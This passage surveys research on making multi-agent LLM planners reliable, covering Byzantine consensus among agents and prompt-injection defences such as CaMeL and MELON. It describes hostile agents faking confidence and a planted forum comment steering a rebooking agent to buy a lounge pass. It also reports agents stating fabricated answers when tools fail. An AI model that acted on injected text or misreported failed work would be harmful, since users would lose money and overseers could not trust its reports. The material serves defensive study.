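*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this favourable case on 12 tasks where a program could score every attempt, including writing fast code for graphics chips, producing formal proofs and developing software exploits. With a budget of 100 agents, ten teams of ten beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. They also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tried one. Collaboration raised the average quality of an attempt, and the program could choose among ten results, whereas a single large team produces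 only one.

Most requests come without such a test, so a model has to judge the attempts. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) compared three ways of doing this: having the model check each attempt, having it compare attempts in pairs, and taking a majority vote. More attempts raised the chance that at least one was right, but the models were poor at identifying which one. GPT-5 sometimes rejected a correct attempt even when it had only one to judge.

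An agent whose actions have real effects, such as booking flights, can't make several attempts and keep the best one. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) simulates the attempts instead. A model predicts what each tool would return, the agent works through several complete attempts using those predictions, and only the attempt with the highest predicted score runs for real. On τ-bench, GPT-5.4 succeeded on 52% of tasks with one simulated attempt, 66% with two and 79% with sixteen. On AppWorld, where agents use simulated phone and web apps, sixteen attempts raised success from 52% to 65%.

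These are large gains, and most of the τ-bench improvement came from the first few attempts. But good selection depends on accurate predictions. If the booking system is down and the simulator predicts that it will work, a plan that relies on it will get a high score and then fail.

### Taking over after a failure

A reserve planner avoids choosing between plans, but it has to know when to start. Suppose the first planner succeeds with probability p, a check notices a share d of its failures, and the reserve succeeds in a share r of the cases it takes over. If the check never rejects good work, overall success is

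p + (1 − p) · d · r

If the first planner succeeds on 80% of tasks and the reserve planner recovers 80% of the failures passed to it, a perfect check gives an overall success rate of 96%. A check that misses half of the failures gives 88%, so improving the check may be worth more than improving the reserve.

Agents often fail without reporting it. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) ran four agents 2,100 times with injected tool faults, using real files, databases and a local web server. The agents recovered correctly in 19% to 68% of runs and stated a wrong answer as fact in 6% to 26%. The type of fault mattered more than the model. When a tool refused a request, agents tended to admit failure, but when it returned partial data, they fabricated answers in up to 38% of runs. A reserve planner that starts only after an error message or an admission of failure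 would never start in those cases.

A monitor that compared the agent's work with the tools' outputs, and told the agent what to correct, raised correct recovery from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. The monitor checks evidence rather than producing another plan, which may be why it catches errors that a second planner would repeat.

Handing a task to a reserve planner can also do damage. If the booking system times out after it has issued the ticket, the call looks like a failure and the reserve planner buys a second ticket. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes a small wrapper that checks whether the intended result already exists before any retry. Ordinary retry code needs the same check for payments and other actions that are hard to reverse.

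### Which part to duplicate

Robots and game agents often divide the work between a planner, which sets subtasks, and a controller, which chooses each movement. *CREATE* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured how well each part tolerates hardware errors. The main test system was JARVIS-1, an agent that plays Minecraft. Its planner is a language model with about 8 billion parameters, and its controller is much smaller. The researchers flipped random bits in the results of the models' calculations, as happens when a chip runs at too low a voltage to save power.

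The planner's success collapsed at an error rate of about 2 in 100 million bits, while the controller kept working until about 1 in 10,000, a rate 5,000 times higher. Part of the reason is that the planner runs less often. One bad instruction from it can misdirect hundreds of movements, whereas the controller chooses again at the next step and can correct itself. The other part is how the language model handles its internal values, a few of which are far larger than the others. The model repeatedly rescales these values using their average and spread, so one large error distorts all of them. In one example, a single fault moved the average from 5.36 to 9.93.

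This is a reason to duplicate the planner before the controller. Duplicating the planner would also take less computation in JARVIS-1, where one planner call takes about as much as 52 controller steps and a task can run to thousands of steps. Random bit flips are close to the independent faults for which redundancy works best.

Duplicating every calculation was highly reliable, but it at least doubled the computation, which was too much for a battery-powered machine. Xie and colleagues instead added a circuit that sets implausibly large results to zero. At an error rate of 1 in 100,000, this alone raised the planner's success at making a wooden pickaxe from 0% to 85%, for about 0.1% more power. These errors are easy to recognise by their size, but a similar check would not catch a planner that misreads a fare rule, because the resulting plan is plausible.

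*Alpha* (2026) compared a language-model planner with a fixed script on the same 75 episodes of robots handling objects. Both succeeded in the same 33 of the 60 episodes with physical faults or no fault. In the 15 episodes with corrupted planner output, the script succeeded every time and the language model never did. Switching to the script would not have helped with the physical faults, but keeping it as a backup could have rescued the episodes with corrupted plans.

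### Groups of agents on longer tasks

Most of the evidence so far concerns single decisions or well-defined puzzles, but *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with groups on tasks that require many steps and tools. The latest version covers 260 combinations of model, task and design, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Groups and single agents had the same tools, prompts and total computing budget.

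In the independent design, several agents worked separately and the program joined their outputs. In the central design, a coordinator assigned work and checked the results. In the debate design, agents exchanged arguments until they agreed. A fourth design, left out of the table below, combined the central and debate designs. Its score fell the least of the four on Minecraft crafting (39%) and software repair (2%). The table gives the change relative to the single agent's score.

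| Task | Single agent's success | Independent | Central | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis (Finance-Agent) | 34.9% | +57% | +81% | +75% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | −35% | 0% | +9% |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | +2% | −19% | – |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | −15% | −3% | −5% |
| Crafting in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | −70% | −50% | −42% |
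| Office tasks (WorkBench) | 62.9% | −11% | −1% | +6% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, since one can read the news while another goes through company filings and a third looks at operations. Crafting an item in Minecraft instead takes a short series of actions, each of which depends on the last. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. A centrally coordinated group assigned one agent to the recipe and a second to the inventory, which every agent could already see, and left the third to do the only useful work. Because the computation budget was fixed, messages between the agents also used up computation that the single agent spent on the task.

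Neither result is a clean test of redundant planners. The financial gains come mostly from dividing the work, whereas redundant planners are all given the same decision. The independent design seems closer to redundancy, but its program never compared answers or took a vote, so its 70% loss on PlanCraft is weak evidence about majority voting.

Kim, Gu and colleagues also suggest that extra agents tend to make things worse once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. The table fits this threshold loosely, with office tasks as a partial exception. But the data cover only six kinds of task, and the statistical term for the threshold is no longer clearly significant once the analysis accounts for that. If the pattern is real, groups should help newer models less than they helped these, because newer models score higher on their own.

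The study reports that independent groups "amplify" errors 17.2 times and central groups 4.4 times. These figures estimate, from the agents' logs, how much extra computational work coordination failures caused, not how many more answers were wrong. Single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks on average, so wrong answers could not have increased 17-fold. By the study's average success rates, central groups failed about as often as single agents, and independent groups about 1.18 times as often. The amplification figures also did not help predict success once the analysis included the other measurements.

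### One planner with the same budget

Five planners can look better than one simply because they use five times as much computation. A fair test gives the single planner the same total computation, either to reason for longer or to generate several answers and choose among them by vote.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine published studies on this basis. Groups of communicating agents beat a single answer from one model in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared when the group was compared with a vote over several separate answers. Compared with such votes and other budget-matched methods, groups scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average. Six of the nine studies were designed to question multi-agent systems, so this average probably makes groups look worse than a random selection of studies would.

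One of the nine, by Choi and colleagues (2025), isolates the effect of debate. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time, and a vote over five agents' first answers was right 74.7% of the time. After the same agents had debated, which took more computation, the figure fell to 71.5%.

A simple model shows how discussion can lower accuracy. Suppose that in each round an agent with a wrong answer corrects it with probability a, and an agent with a right answer abandons it with probability b. Accuracy then moves towards a/(a + b), wherever it started. If a is 30% and b is 10%, accuracy moves towards 75%, so a group that starts at 60% improves and one that starts at 90% gets worse. Real agents don't switch at constant rates, but the model offers one reason why strong planners might gain less from debate than weak ones.

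Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a debate among five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 250 exam questions. The three rounds took 15 calls but used as many tokens as about 22 separate answers, because the agents also had to read one another's messages. The debate scored 56.7%. A vote over 16 separate answers used fewer tokens and scored 58.1%, though the difference in accuracy could be chance. More worryingly, the debaters ended up unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five separate answers. A program that pauses when planners disagree would therefore lose much of its protection if it let them debate first.

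The same budget can instead let a single agent think for longer. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared one agent with five group designs under equal limits on thinking tokens, using questions that require several linked facts. The table shows averages over four models and two sets of questions.

| Thinking tokens allowed | One agent | Debate | Separate answers and a judge |
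| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

With 100 tokens, models hardly reason. At 1,000, dividing the budget leaves each member of a group too few tokens, and the single agent performs best. At 10,000, all three designs perform about equally, and the single agent does not use its full budget. Tran and Kiela use information theory to explain the pattern. They point out that a message an agent writes from its context cannot contain more information about the answer than the context itself. However, this limit applies to an ideal reader. Real models overlook things in long contexts, so a second reader can find what the first missed.

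The agents in this experiment had no tools, and none of the planners broke down. Letting a planner think longer doesn't help if it crashes or returns nonsense, so a reserve planner can be worthwhile even when a second opinion is not.

### What happens under noise

Tran and Kiela also come closest to testing groups of planners under injected noise. They corrupted the text given to Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open model, and compared a single agent with a pipeline in which a planner split the question into steps, workers answered them in order and a final model call combined the results. Both had 1,000 thinking tokens.

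The single agent did better than the pipeline when random words or mask symbols replaced 30% of the text, but the pipeline did better at 70%. It had no such advantage when the researchers deleted text or added irrelevant sentences. Splitting a question into steps seems to help a model work around badly corrupted text, but only when the damage is far greater than a mislabelled baggage rule. Each worker in the pipeline had a different job, so the result doesn't show that redundancy helps.

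A direct test would give one planner and several redundant planners the same faulty tools and the same total budget. No such test seems to have appeared in 2026. AgentNoiseBench's tuned noise would suit this test because it blocks some routes to an answer but leaves at least one open. Three planners searching separately might find the open route more often than one planner searching three times as long. But a vote among them would add little if they all read the same corrupted record.

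## Groups in which some planners are faulty or hostile

A hostile planner does more harm to a vote than an ordinary mistaken one, because it can vote for the wrong option every time. Suppose a group faces a yes-or-no decision, one member always votes wrongly, and each of the others errs independently 20% of the time. A group of three then fails 36% of the time, more often than a single honest planner, because both honest members must be right. A group of five fails 18.1% of the time, which is only slightly better than a single honest planner, compared with 5.8% when all five are honest.

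Computer scientists call a faulty or hostile planner in a group a *Byzantine agent*. It may send wrong or inconsistent messages, and the other members don't know which planner it is.

### The Byzantine generals problem

The name "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). Several generals surround a city and must agree, by messenger, whether to attack or retreat. Some may be traitors, who can tell one colleague "attack" and another "retreat". The loyal generals must all adopt the same plan, and a few traitors must not be able to make them adopt a bad one. The paper was motivated by the problem of broken computer components that send conflicting data to different parts of a system.

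Three generals cannot cope with one traitor. Suppose the commander orders Lieutenant 1 to attack, and Lieutenant 2 reports that his own order was to retreat. Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave two different orders, and Lieutenant 1 can't tell which. He has to obey the commander because the commander may be loyal. But a loyal Lieutenant 2 must obey his own order for the same reason, so a treacherous commander can make one lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

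A fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two which order he received, then follows the majority of the three versions he has. In general, withstanding m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 generals, so traitors must make up less than a third of the group.

The limit disappears if the generals can sign their messages with signatures that nobody can forge, because Lieutenant 2 can then no longer misreport an order. It also doesn't apply when one trusted program collects every planner's answer and counts the votes. No planner can then give different answers to different members, and the right answer wins whenever more than half of the group gives it. The one-third limit matters when planners message one another directly and have no vote counter they all trust, for instance because different companies run them.

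### Where language models depart from the theory

The proof assumes that a loyal general carries out his instructions exactly, but a language model may misread a message or answer the same message differently on two occasions. Classical methods also treat a message as either correct or incorrect, whereas planners often have to judge which of several plausible plans is better.

Lamport and colleagues did not try to define a bad plan. They pointed out that a few traitors can change the result of a majority vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, and argued that neither choice could then be called bad. The second claim doesn't hold for planners. If four honest planners split evenly between a flight that lands before the meeting and one that lands after it, a single hostile vote can make the traveller miss the meeting.

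Groups of models can fail to agree even when none of them is hostile. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to agree on one whole number between 0 and 50. Any agent's starting number was a valid answer. Only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement (67.4% with the larger of two Qwen3 models and 15.8% with the smaller). Larger groups did worse. Warning the larger model that traitors might be present lowered its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, although there were none.

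Groups reached agreement even less often when they actually contained hostile members. They mostly ran out of time and seldom settled on a corrupted value. A rebooking agent that failed this way would miss the 11:15 because its planners had not yet agreed.

A classical remedy is to trim extreme values. Before choosing its next number, each agent discards the B highest and B lowest proposals it received, where B is the number of traitors. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tried this with 15 honest agents running a small Llama model. In theory, such a group can withstand seven traitors. At one setting, two traitors cut agreement to 10% of runs, and trimming raised it to 100%. Each figure comes from ten runs, but the pattern held across settings. Trimming worked even when the researchers overestimated the number of traitors, which matters because a designer rarely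 knows the true number.

The traitors in this experiment did not know about the filter and pushed towards the ends of the range. Anand and Pappas note that a cleverer traitor could get past it by proposing numbers from the middle. A more basic difficulty is that flight plans have no highest or lowest, so agents need some other way to rank one another's proposals before they can trim them.

### Ranking answers by confidence

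Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, ranked answers by confidence. Their method, CP-WBFT, gives every agent's answer a confidence score between 0 and 1. One version asks the model for the score. In the other, a small classifier estimates the score from the model's internal activity as it writes the answer. The researchers trained this classifier on right and wrong answers, and using it requires access to the model's internals.

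Each agent switches to a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. The group then adopts the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence and counts supporters only to break ties, so one agent can overrule six others.

Zheng and colleagues report that the method still works when six in seven agents are bad, far above the classical limit. With the classifier, the group chose the right answer every time in arithmetic and in a test of whether models respond appropriately to requests that sound dangerous.

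The experiment was much easier than that description suggests. The bad agents were weaker models trying to answer correctly, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo alongside GPT-4o mini. Each test had ten questions, which the researchers selected because strong models tended to get them right and weak ones wrong. Even so, in the version that asks for a confidence score, 59% to 70% of the agents' arithmetic answers were right before they exchanged any messages, so the six "bad" agents must have been right more than half the time. On the safety questions, where these agents did worse, this version's group answer was right only 20% to 40% of the time.

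The classifier version started from a harder position, with exactly one answer in seven right, as it would be if the good agent were always right and the others always wrong. The results then depended on the *communication graph*, which is the set of links that determines which agents receive messages from which others. When every agent received messages from every other, all seven ended up right. In a chain, three did. In a star, where all messages pass through a central agent, only two did if the central agent was bad.

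These numbers would result if only the good agent's immediate neighbours copied its answer. The experiment therefore mostly shows that the classifier could recognise the right answer on ten selected questions. In a broader test, the same kind of classifier judged only about 85% of arithmetic answers correctly.

These results are consistent with the one-third limit, which concerns what a method can guarantee against any possible behaviour. Weak models that make honest mistakes are far from the worst case. Anand and Pappas make the same point about their own filter, which also kept working with more traitors than the theory covers.

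### Agents that score their neighbours

A hostile agent can defeat the simpler version of CP-WBFT by claiming full confidence. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) removed this weakness with Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), in which agents ignore what others claim about themselves.

Each agent answers the question and scores its own answer between 0 and 1. It sends the answer to its neighbours and uses its own model to score the answers it receives. Among the received answers that score lower than its own, it drops the worst F, where F is the number of bad neighbours the designer wants to withstand. It then revises its answer using the remaining answers, or keeps its old answer if none is better. The group repeats the exchange for T rounds.

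With n agents and T rounds, this takes n(1 + 2T) model calls. Each agent makes one call for its first answer, then one for scoring and one for revising in every round. Seven agents and six rounds take 91 calls, compared with seven for a plain vote. Having more neighbours makes each prompt longer but doesn't add calls.

The communication graph must also have enough links. For any two groups of agents with no member in common, at least one group must contain an agent with at least F + 1 neighbours outside that group. Every agent can then ignore F neighbours without cutting the network into isolated parts. The method also assumes that no reliable agent has more than F bad neighbours.

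The condition ensures that messages can still get through, and a reliable agent discards any answer that it scored below every reliable agent's answer. But the scores can still be wrong, so the agent will keep a false answer that is persuasive enough to score above a true one.

In the main test, one of seven agents was hostile, sending answers from a weak model and claiming a confidence of 1.0. Four of the honest agents ran GPT-5 and two ran GPT-4o. On 30 commonsense questions, with every agent connected to every other, average accuracy under CP-WBFT fell from 69% to 14% as honest agents adopted the hostile agent's answers. Under SAC, it started and ended at 69.5%. These averages include the hostile agent; the honest agents alone were right about 81% of the time.

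The next table shows only the strong honest agents, before and after six rounds, with all agents connected.

| Questions | Strong model | Liars among seven agents | CP-WBFT | SAC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commonsense, 30 questions | GPT-5 | 1 | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| School competition maths, 100 problems | GPT-4o mini | 1 | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| School competition maths, 500 problems | Qwen3-4B | 1 | 68% → 47% | 68% → 72% |
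| AIME 2025, harder maths | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1 | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT-25, harder maths | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

SAC mostly preserved strong agents' accuracy, raising it in one of the five tests and lowering it slightly in the others. Weaker agents gained more. Their accuracy on the 500 maths problems rose from 42% to 55%.

The GPT-5.6 Sol result is a good reason to try a plain vote first. All four honest agents solved every problem on their own, so they would have outvoted the three liars every time if a trusted program had counted everyone's first answers. But after six rounds of discussion, the honest agents were right only 93% of the time. SAC makes more sense when no such program exists or when weaker agents need to learn from stronger ones.

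The attack was also aimed at CP-WBFT and faked confidence scores, which SAC does not use. A hostile agent that knew about SAC would instead write answers designed to score well. Each agent scores all its neighbours' answers in a single prompt, so hostile text in one answer might also affect the scores of the others. SAC's scoring step has not been tested against adaptive attacks like those that Nasr and colleagues used against detectors. Lee and colleagues also point out that an agent that is confidently wrong may give correct answers low scores and discard them.

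*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) gives the scoring to separate evaluator agents. Workers answer without talking to one another, and every evaluator scores every answer. The system combines the evaluators' lists of scores by taking their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the lists. A few extreme lists can't move this point far, so the scores stay useful as long as most evaluators are honest. The evaluators also have to be competent, since honest evaluators that all miss the same error will still pick the wrong answer.

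### How links between agents spread or contain errors

Earlier work suggested that a group's structure largely determines how much damage one bad member does. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, put one faulty agent in six existing systems. Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical systems, where one agent oversees others that talk among themselves. It fell by 10.5% in flat systems, where all agents talk as equals, and by 23.7% in linear ones, where each agent hands its work to the next.

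Redundancy may explain this better than hierarchy does. In one hierarchical system, a judge heard two debaters answer the same question, so it could compare the faulty answer with another. In both linear systems, only the faulty agent wrote the code or solution, and the agents after it had to work with what they received. The type of task may also have affected the comparison. Faulty agents did the most harm in programming, where performance fell by 22.6%, compared with 4.7% in translation. The linear and flat categories each included a system that did only programming, but the hierarchical category did not.

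Huang and colleagues recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance in the more vulnerable systems by telling agents to challenge one another's work and by adding an inspector that corrected messages. But the inspector is also a model, and the study did not test what happens when the inspector is faulty.

Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Ties*, made a cleaner comparison by giving every agent the same information and the same job, such as predicting whether a patient would return to hospital. The researchers ran each group normally, then again with some agents' answers replaced by biased ones, and counted how many later decisions changed. Decisions changed most in chains and rings and least in fully connected and mesh networks. In a star, corrupting the central agent had more effect than corrupting an outer one.

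When later decisions changed, some models adopted the planted bias, some became erratic, and some moved away from it. Many of these changes disappeared when the system combined the agents' answers into a final decision, so an auditor who checked only that decision would miss them.

More links help an honest agent hear several independent versions, but they also let a dishonest agent reach more of the others. In the CP-WBFT tests, the fully connected network did best when the classifier supplied honest confidence scores and worst when one agent faked its score. In the second case, its accuracy on the commonsense questions fell to 14%, while a network with fewer links scored 37%. Adding links is therefore safe only if agents are good at rejecting bad messages.

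In *Colosseum* (2026), agents had to schedule meetings while hostile members kept repeating the same false claim, for instance that a colleague would be away all week. On most graphs, belief in the claim grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents spreading it, though the quality of the final schedule suffered less. The agents seem to have treated repetition as evidence, even though every copy of the claim came from the same conspiracy.

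### Groups designed to withstand failure

A designer can also search for a group structure that tolerates failures. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ResMAS*, did this for random breakdowns. In each round, every agent had a probability p of giving a random answer. If F(p) is the group's accuracy at that error rate, its score is

R = (1/F(0)) ∫ F(p) dp, for p from 0 to 1

Zhou and colleagues call this resilience, but it is the robustness ratio averaged over all error rates. They estimated it from six rates, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. A single agent whose random answers were always wrong would score 0.5. A group that kept its full accuracy up to p = 0.8 and then fell to zero accuracy would score 0.9.

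To find good structures, they trained a small network to predict how a group would perform, then used its predictions to train a language model that proposes communication graphs. They also rewrote each agent's instructions using cases in which its neighbours had corrected or misled it. With ten agents and ten links, the resulting groups scored 0.81 on hard maths problems, against 0.79 for the best competing method. The largest gain, from 0.73 to 0.82, was on a chess task with ten agents and 20 links.

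Adding agents helped more than adding links. On the maths problems, tripling the links among 10 agents left the score at about 0.81, while using 20 agents raised it to about 0.85. In Zhou and colleagues' example, their method gave every agent the same number of links, whereas a competing method routed much of the traffic through one agent and left others isolated.

A score of 0.85 is close to the practical maximum, but random answers are easy to outvote. If 16 of 20 agents give random answers to a maths problem, few of those answers will match, and four agents that agree on the right answer can still win. Sixteen hostile agents would all give the same wrong answer and outvote the other four. *ResMAS* therefore provides evidence about crashes and garbled output, but little about attacks.

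*AutoRAS* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) included attacks in the search. The system builds a group from a small vocabulary of parts, such as "run these agents in parallel", "check this result" and "merge the answers", and then runs it. A monitoring model checks the log for attacks that got through and for internal failures. Correct answers raise a design's reward, while safety failures and cost lower it. The search learns to produce designs in proportion to their reward, so it keeps several good ones.

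The researchers attacked the groups through the input and through the agents' memory, tools and messages to each other. The table shows average accuracy over four sets of tasks covering general knowledge, document questions, maths and programming. Every system used GPT-4o mini.

| System | No attack | Under attack | Robustness ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One model, one answer | 58.0% | 50.4% | 0.87 |
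| Vote over several answers from one model | 60.6% | 55.0% | 0.91 |
| Debate | 57.1% | 49.8% | 0.87 |
| AFlow, a search for accurate designs | 71.5% | 57.3% | 0.80 |
| *AutoRAS* | 74.3% | 72.1% | 0.97 |

AFlow shows the danger of searching for accuracy alone. It performed nearly as well as *AutoRAS* without an attack but lost 14 points under attack. A plain vote held up better than debate, perhaps because the answers in a vote could not influence one another.

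Feedback about safety failures was the most important component. When the researchers removed it, accuracy under attack on the general-knowledge questions fell from 82.4% to 71.9%. The resulting designs often required a second source before a risky tool call. Such a rule might have prevented the lounge-pass purchase in the rebooking task, unless the second source was another planner reading the same forum.

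*AutoRAS* had an advantage over the other systems because it could learn from attacks during training. Yue and colleagues also tested it on stronger variants of these attacks that it had not seen, and its performance fell only slightly further. They limit their claim to the kinds of attack they tested. An attack designed to exploit weaknesses in the finished system would be a harder test.

### From short questions to long tasks

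Almost all of this evidence comes from short questions with known answers. Lee and colleagues tested only groups of seven and nine agents, with one kind of lying agent and single replies, without tools. An agent's task may take 50 steps, and running SAC with seven agents and six rounds at every step would take 4,550 model calls. That delay might make the task fail, for example if the flight being booked sells out.

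Long tasks also give a hostile planner more choices. It can make good proposals for 49 steps, earn high scores, and make a false one only when the agent is about to pay. The other planners can't check that proposal against a known answer, so the error may not be discovered until after the payment. The hostile planner could also write a false note to the group's shared memory.

The original problem is hard because a traitor can tell different members different things, and the experiments have barely tested this behaviour. Berdoz and colleagues did not allow it in their rules, and the traitors in Anand and Pappas's experiment sent the same number to all their neighbours. The liar in the tests of SAC replayed a weak model's answers. If planners message one another directly, a hostile one could tell each neighbour whatever that neighbour is most likely to believe.

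Methods that assume a limit on the number of bad agents lose their guarantee if one hostile page misleads all the planners at once.

Researchers have begun to build more realistic tests. *How Far Does the Poison Travel?* (2026) follows the influence of a hostile message through the later stages of a long task that several agents share. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) adapts AgentDojo to groups in which a coordinator hands work to two to four specialists. Each specialist has its own tools and part of the job, so no second planner could outvote a compromised one.

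## Planners that see different information

A forum comment can mislead every copy of a planner that reads it, but it cannot directly mislead a planner that never receives it. Some designers therefore divide the work so that the model that decides on actions never reads untrusted text. Others run the agent a second time on altered input and compare the tool calls.

### A planner that never opens the web page

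The *dual-LLM pattern* divides the work between two models. A *privileged* model reads the user's request and decides what to do, but sees nothing that comes back from outside. A *quarantined* model reads web pages, emails and other untrusted text, but cannot call tools. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) traces the pattern to a 2023 proposal by Simon Willison.

In the rebooking task, the privileged planner receives the traveller's message and the tool descriptions. Before any search, it fixes the steps: find the cancelled booking, search for flights that land before 3 pm, look up each one's baggage fee, book the cheapest that fits the budget and email the confirmation. When the agent opens the forum, only the quarantined model reads the claim that passengers need a lounge pass. The claim may mislead that model, but the model has no payment tool, its only task is to return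 a baggage fee, and the plan has no step for buying a pass.

The protection comes from keeping the attacker's text away from the model that chooses the actions, not from having the two models vote or check each other's work. A false answer can still do damage. If the comment leads the quarantined model to answer that the 11:15 flight charges €200 for a bag, the program drops that flight and books a worse one, even though it has followed the plan exactly.

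### CaMeL: the plan as a program

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, adds checks on the data. As Nikolaou and colleagues describe it, the privileged model writes its plan in a restricted form of Python, and an interpreter (ordinary software, with no language model) runs it. A simplified plan for the rebooking task might look like this:

```
old = find_booking("9:40 to Vienna")
flights = search_flights("Vienna", arrive_before="15:00")
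for f in flights:
    page = read_page(f.baggage_page)
    f.bag_fee = ask_reader("What does one bag cost?", page, number)
best = cheapest(flights, max_extra=150)
book(best, passenger=old.passenger)
```

Here `ask_reader` calls the quarantined model, which must return a number. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and who may read it, and a value computed from others inherits their labels. The baggage fee's label therefore lists the web page as a source, and so does the label on `best`, because the code used the fee to select it.

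Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a rule, a short function that checks the tool, its arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call. One rule might require the passenger's details to come from the airline's booking record. Another might allow the agent to email the confirmation only to an address the traveller supplied. If hostile text replaced that address with a stranger's, the label would show where the new address came from, and the rule would block the email.

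CaMeL guarantees that text the agent reads cannot add a step to the plan, because the planner finishes the plan before the agent reads any of that text. An attacker can sometimes defeat a detector with better wording, but this guarantee holds for any wording, provided the interpreter works correctly and the user's request is genuine.

CaMeL does not guarantee that the values in the plan are true. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay Joe back for flowers from a particular shop. The agent looks up the price, and planted text inflates it. CaMeL's rule for sending money in AgentDojo requires the recipient to come from the user but doesn't restrict where the amount comes from, so the agent pays Joe too much. The same rule blocks a legitimate request to pay an emailed bill, because the recipient's details are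 in the email. A stricter rule against any outside influence would also block the rebooking, because the baggage fee helps decide which flight to book.

Writing the plan as a program also lets other software inspect it before it runs. Nikolaou and colleagues convert the plan into a map of every path it could take, then use a model checker, a tool that searches such maps exhaustively, to test rules about the order of steps. One rule might be that the agent must never pay before checking the baggage fee. If a path breaks a rule, the checker returns that path, and the planner can repair the plan before the agent makes any tool calls. The map simplifies loops, so the checker sometimes rejects safe plans.

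### Running the agent again without the request

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent read everything and tests its actions instead. At each step, it runs the model a second time with the same tool results but without the user's request or the agent's earlier actions. In place of the request, it inserts a neutral instruction to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it. It then compares the tool calls from the two runs.

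Suppose the agent has read the forum comment and proposes to buy a lounge pass. In the masked run, the agent sees the same comment but not the request about Vienna, and it also proposes to buy a pass. This suggests that the comment, rather than the request, caused the proposal. If the agent had instead proposed to book the 11:15, nothing in the masked run would have led to the same proposal.

The masked run has no other task to finish, so it may follow a planted instruction several steps before the normal run does. MELON therefore keeps a list of the masked run's calls and compares each new call from the normal run with the whole list. It turns a short description of each call into a vector that represents its meaning, and raises an alarm when two vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.8. It ignores the text that accompanies the calls, because that text may differ between the two runs even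 when the hostile call is the same. When Zhu and colleagues included the text in the comparison, attack success rose from 0.95% to 17.33%.

With GPT-4o, MELON raised false alarms on 9 of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks. In all nine, the user had asked the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website, so both runs followed those instructions. Zhu and colleagues argue, reasonably, that these tasks are real security risks, but the user still doesn't get the work done.

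In 73% of 66 attacks that MELON missed, the attacker only wanted the agent to say something, such as recommending an expensive purchase, so there was no hostile tool call to match. In another 15%, the agent already had information that the attacker wanted in the normal run and skipped a call that it made in the masked run. In the rest, the agent invented data or called tools that didn't exist.

The paper also offers a mathematical guarantee for a version with n masked runs, each with a different neutral instruction. If harmless calls have an average similarity of μ and the alarm threshold is θ, the chance of a false alarm is at most

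exp(−2n(θ − μ)²)

With μ = 0.3, θ = 0.5 and 100 runs, this is about 1 in 3,000. A matching formula bounds the chance of missing an attack. Both formulas assume that the runs err independently, but the runs all use the same model and read the same text. The bound on missed attacks also assumes that hostile calls keep producing high similarity scores, which an adaptive attacker would try to prevent.

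### Security, completed tasks and cost

*Trident* (2026) includes an independent test of CaMeL on AgentDojo, and Zhu and colleagues tested their own defence, MELON, on the same benchmark. The table shows results for a standard attack that poses as an important message. The two tests used different models and versions of the benchmark, so each defence is best compared with the undefended agent from the same test.

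| Defence | Model | Tasks solved, no attack | Tasks solved under attack | Attack success | Relative cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | GPT-4.1 | 82.5% | 56.9% | 34.1% | 1 |
| CaMeL | GPT-4.1 | 42.3% | 46.4% | 0% | 2.8 |
| None | GPT-4o | 80.4% | 54.1% | 51.0% | 1 |
| MELON | GPT-4o | 68.0% | 32.9% | 1.0% | about 2 |
| MELON, with the request repeated | GPT-4o | 76.3% | 52.5% | 1.3% | about 2 |

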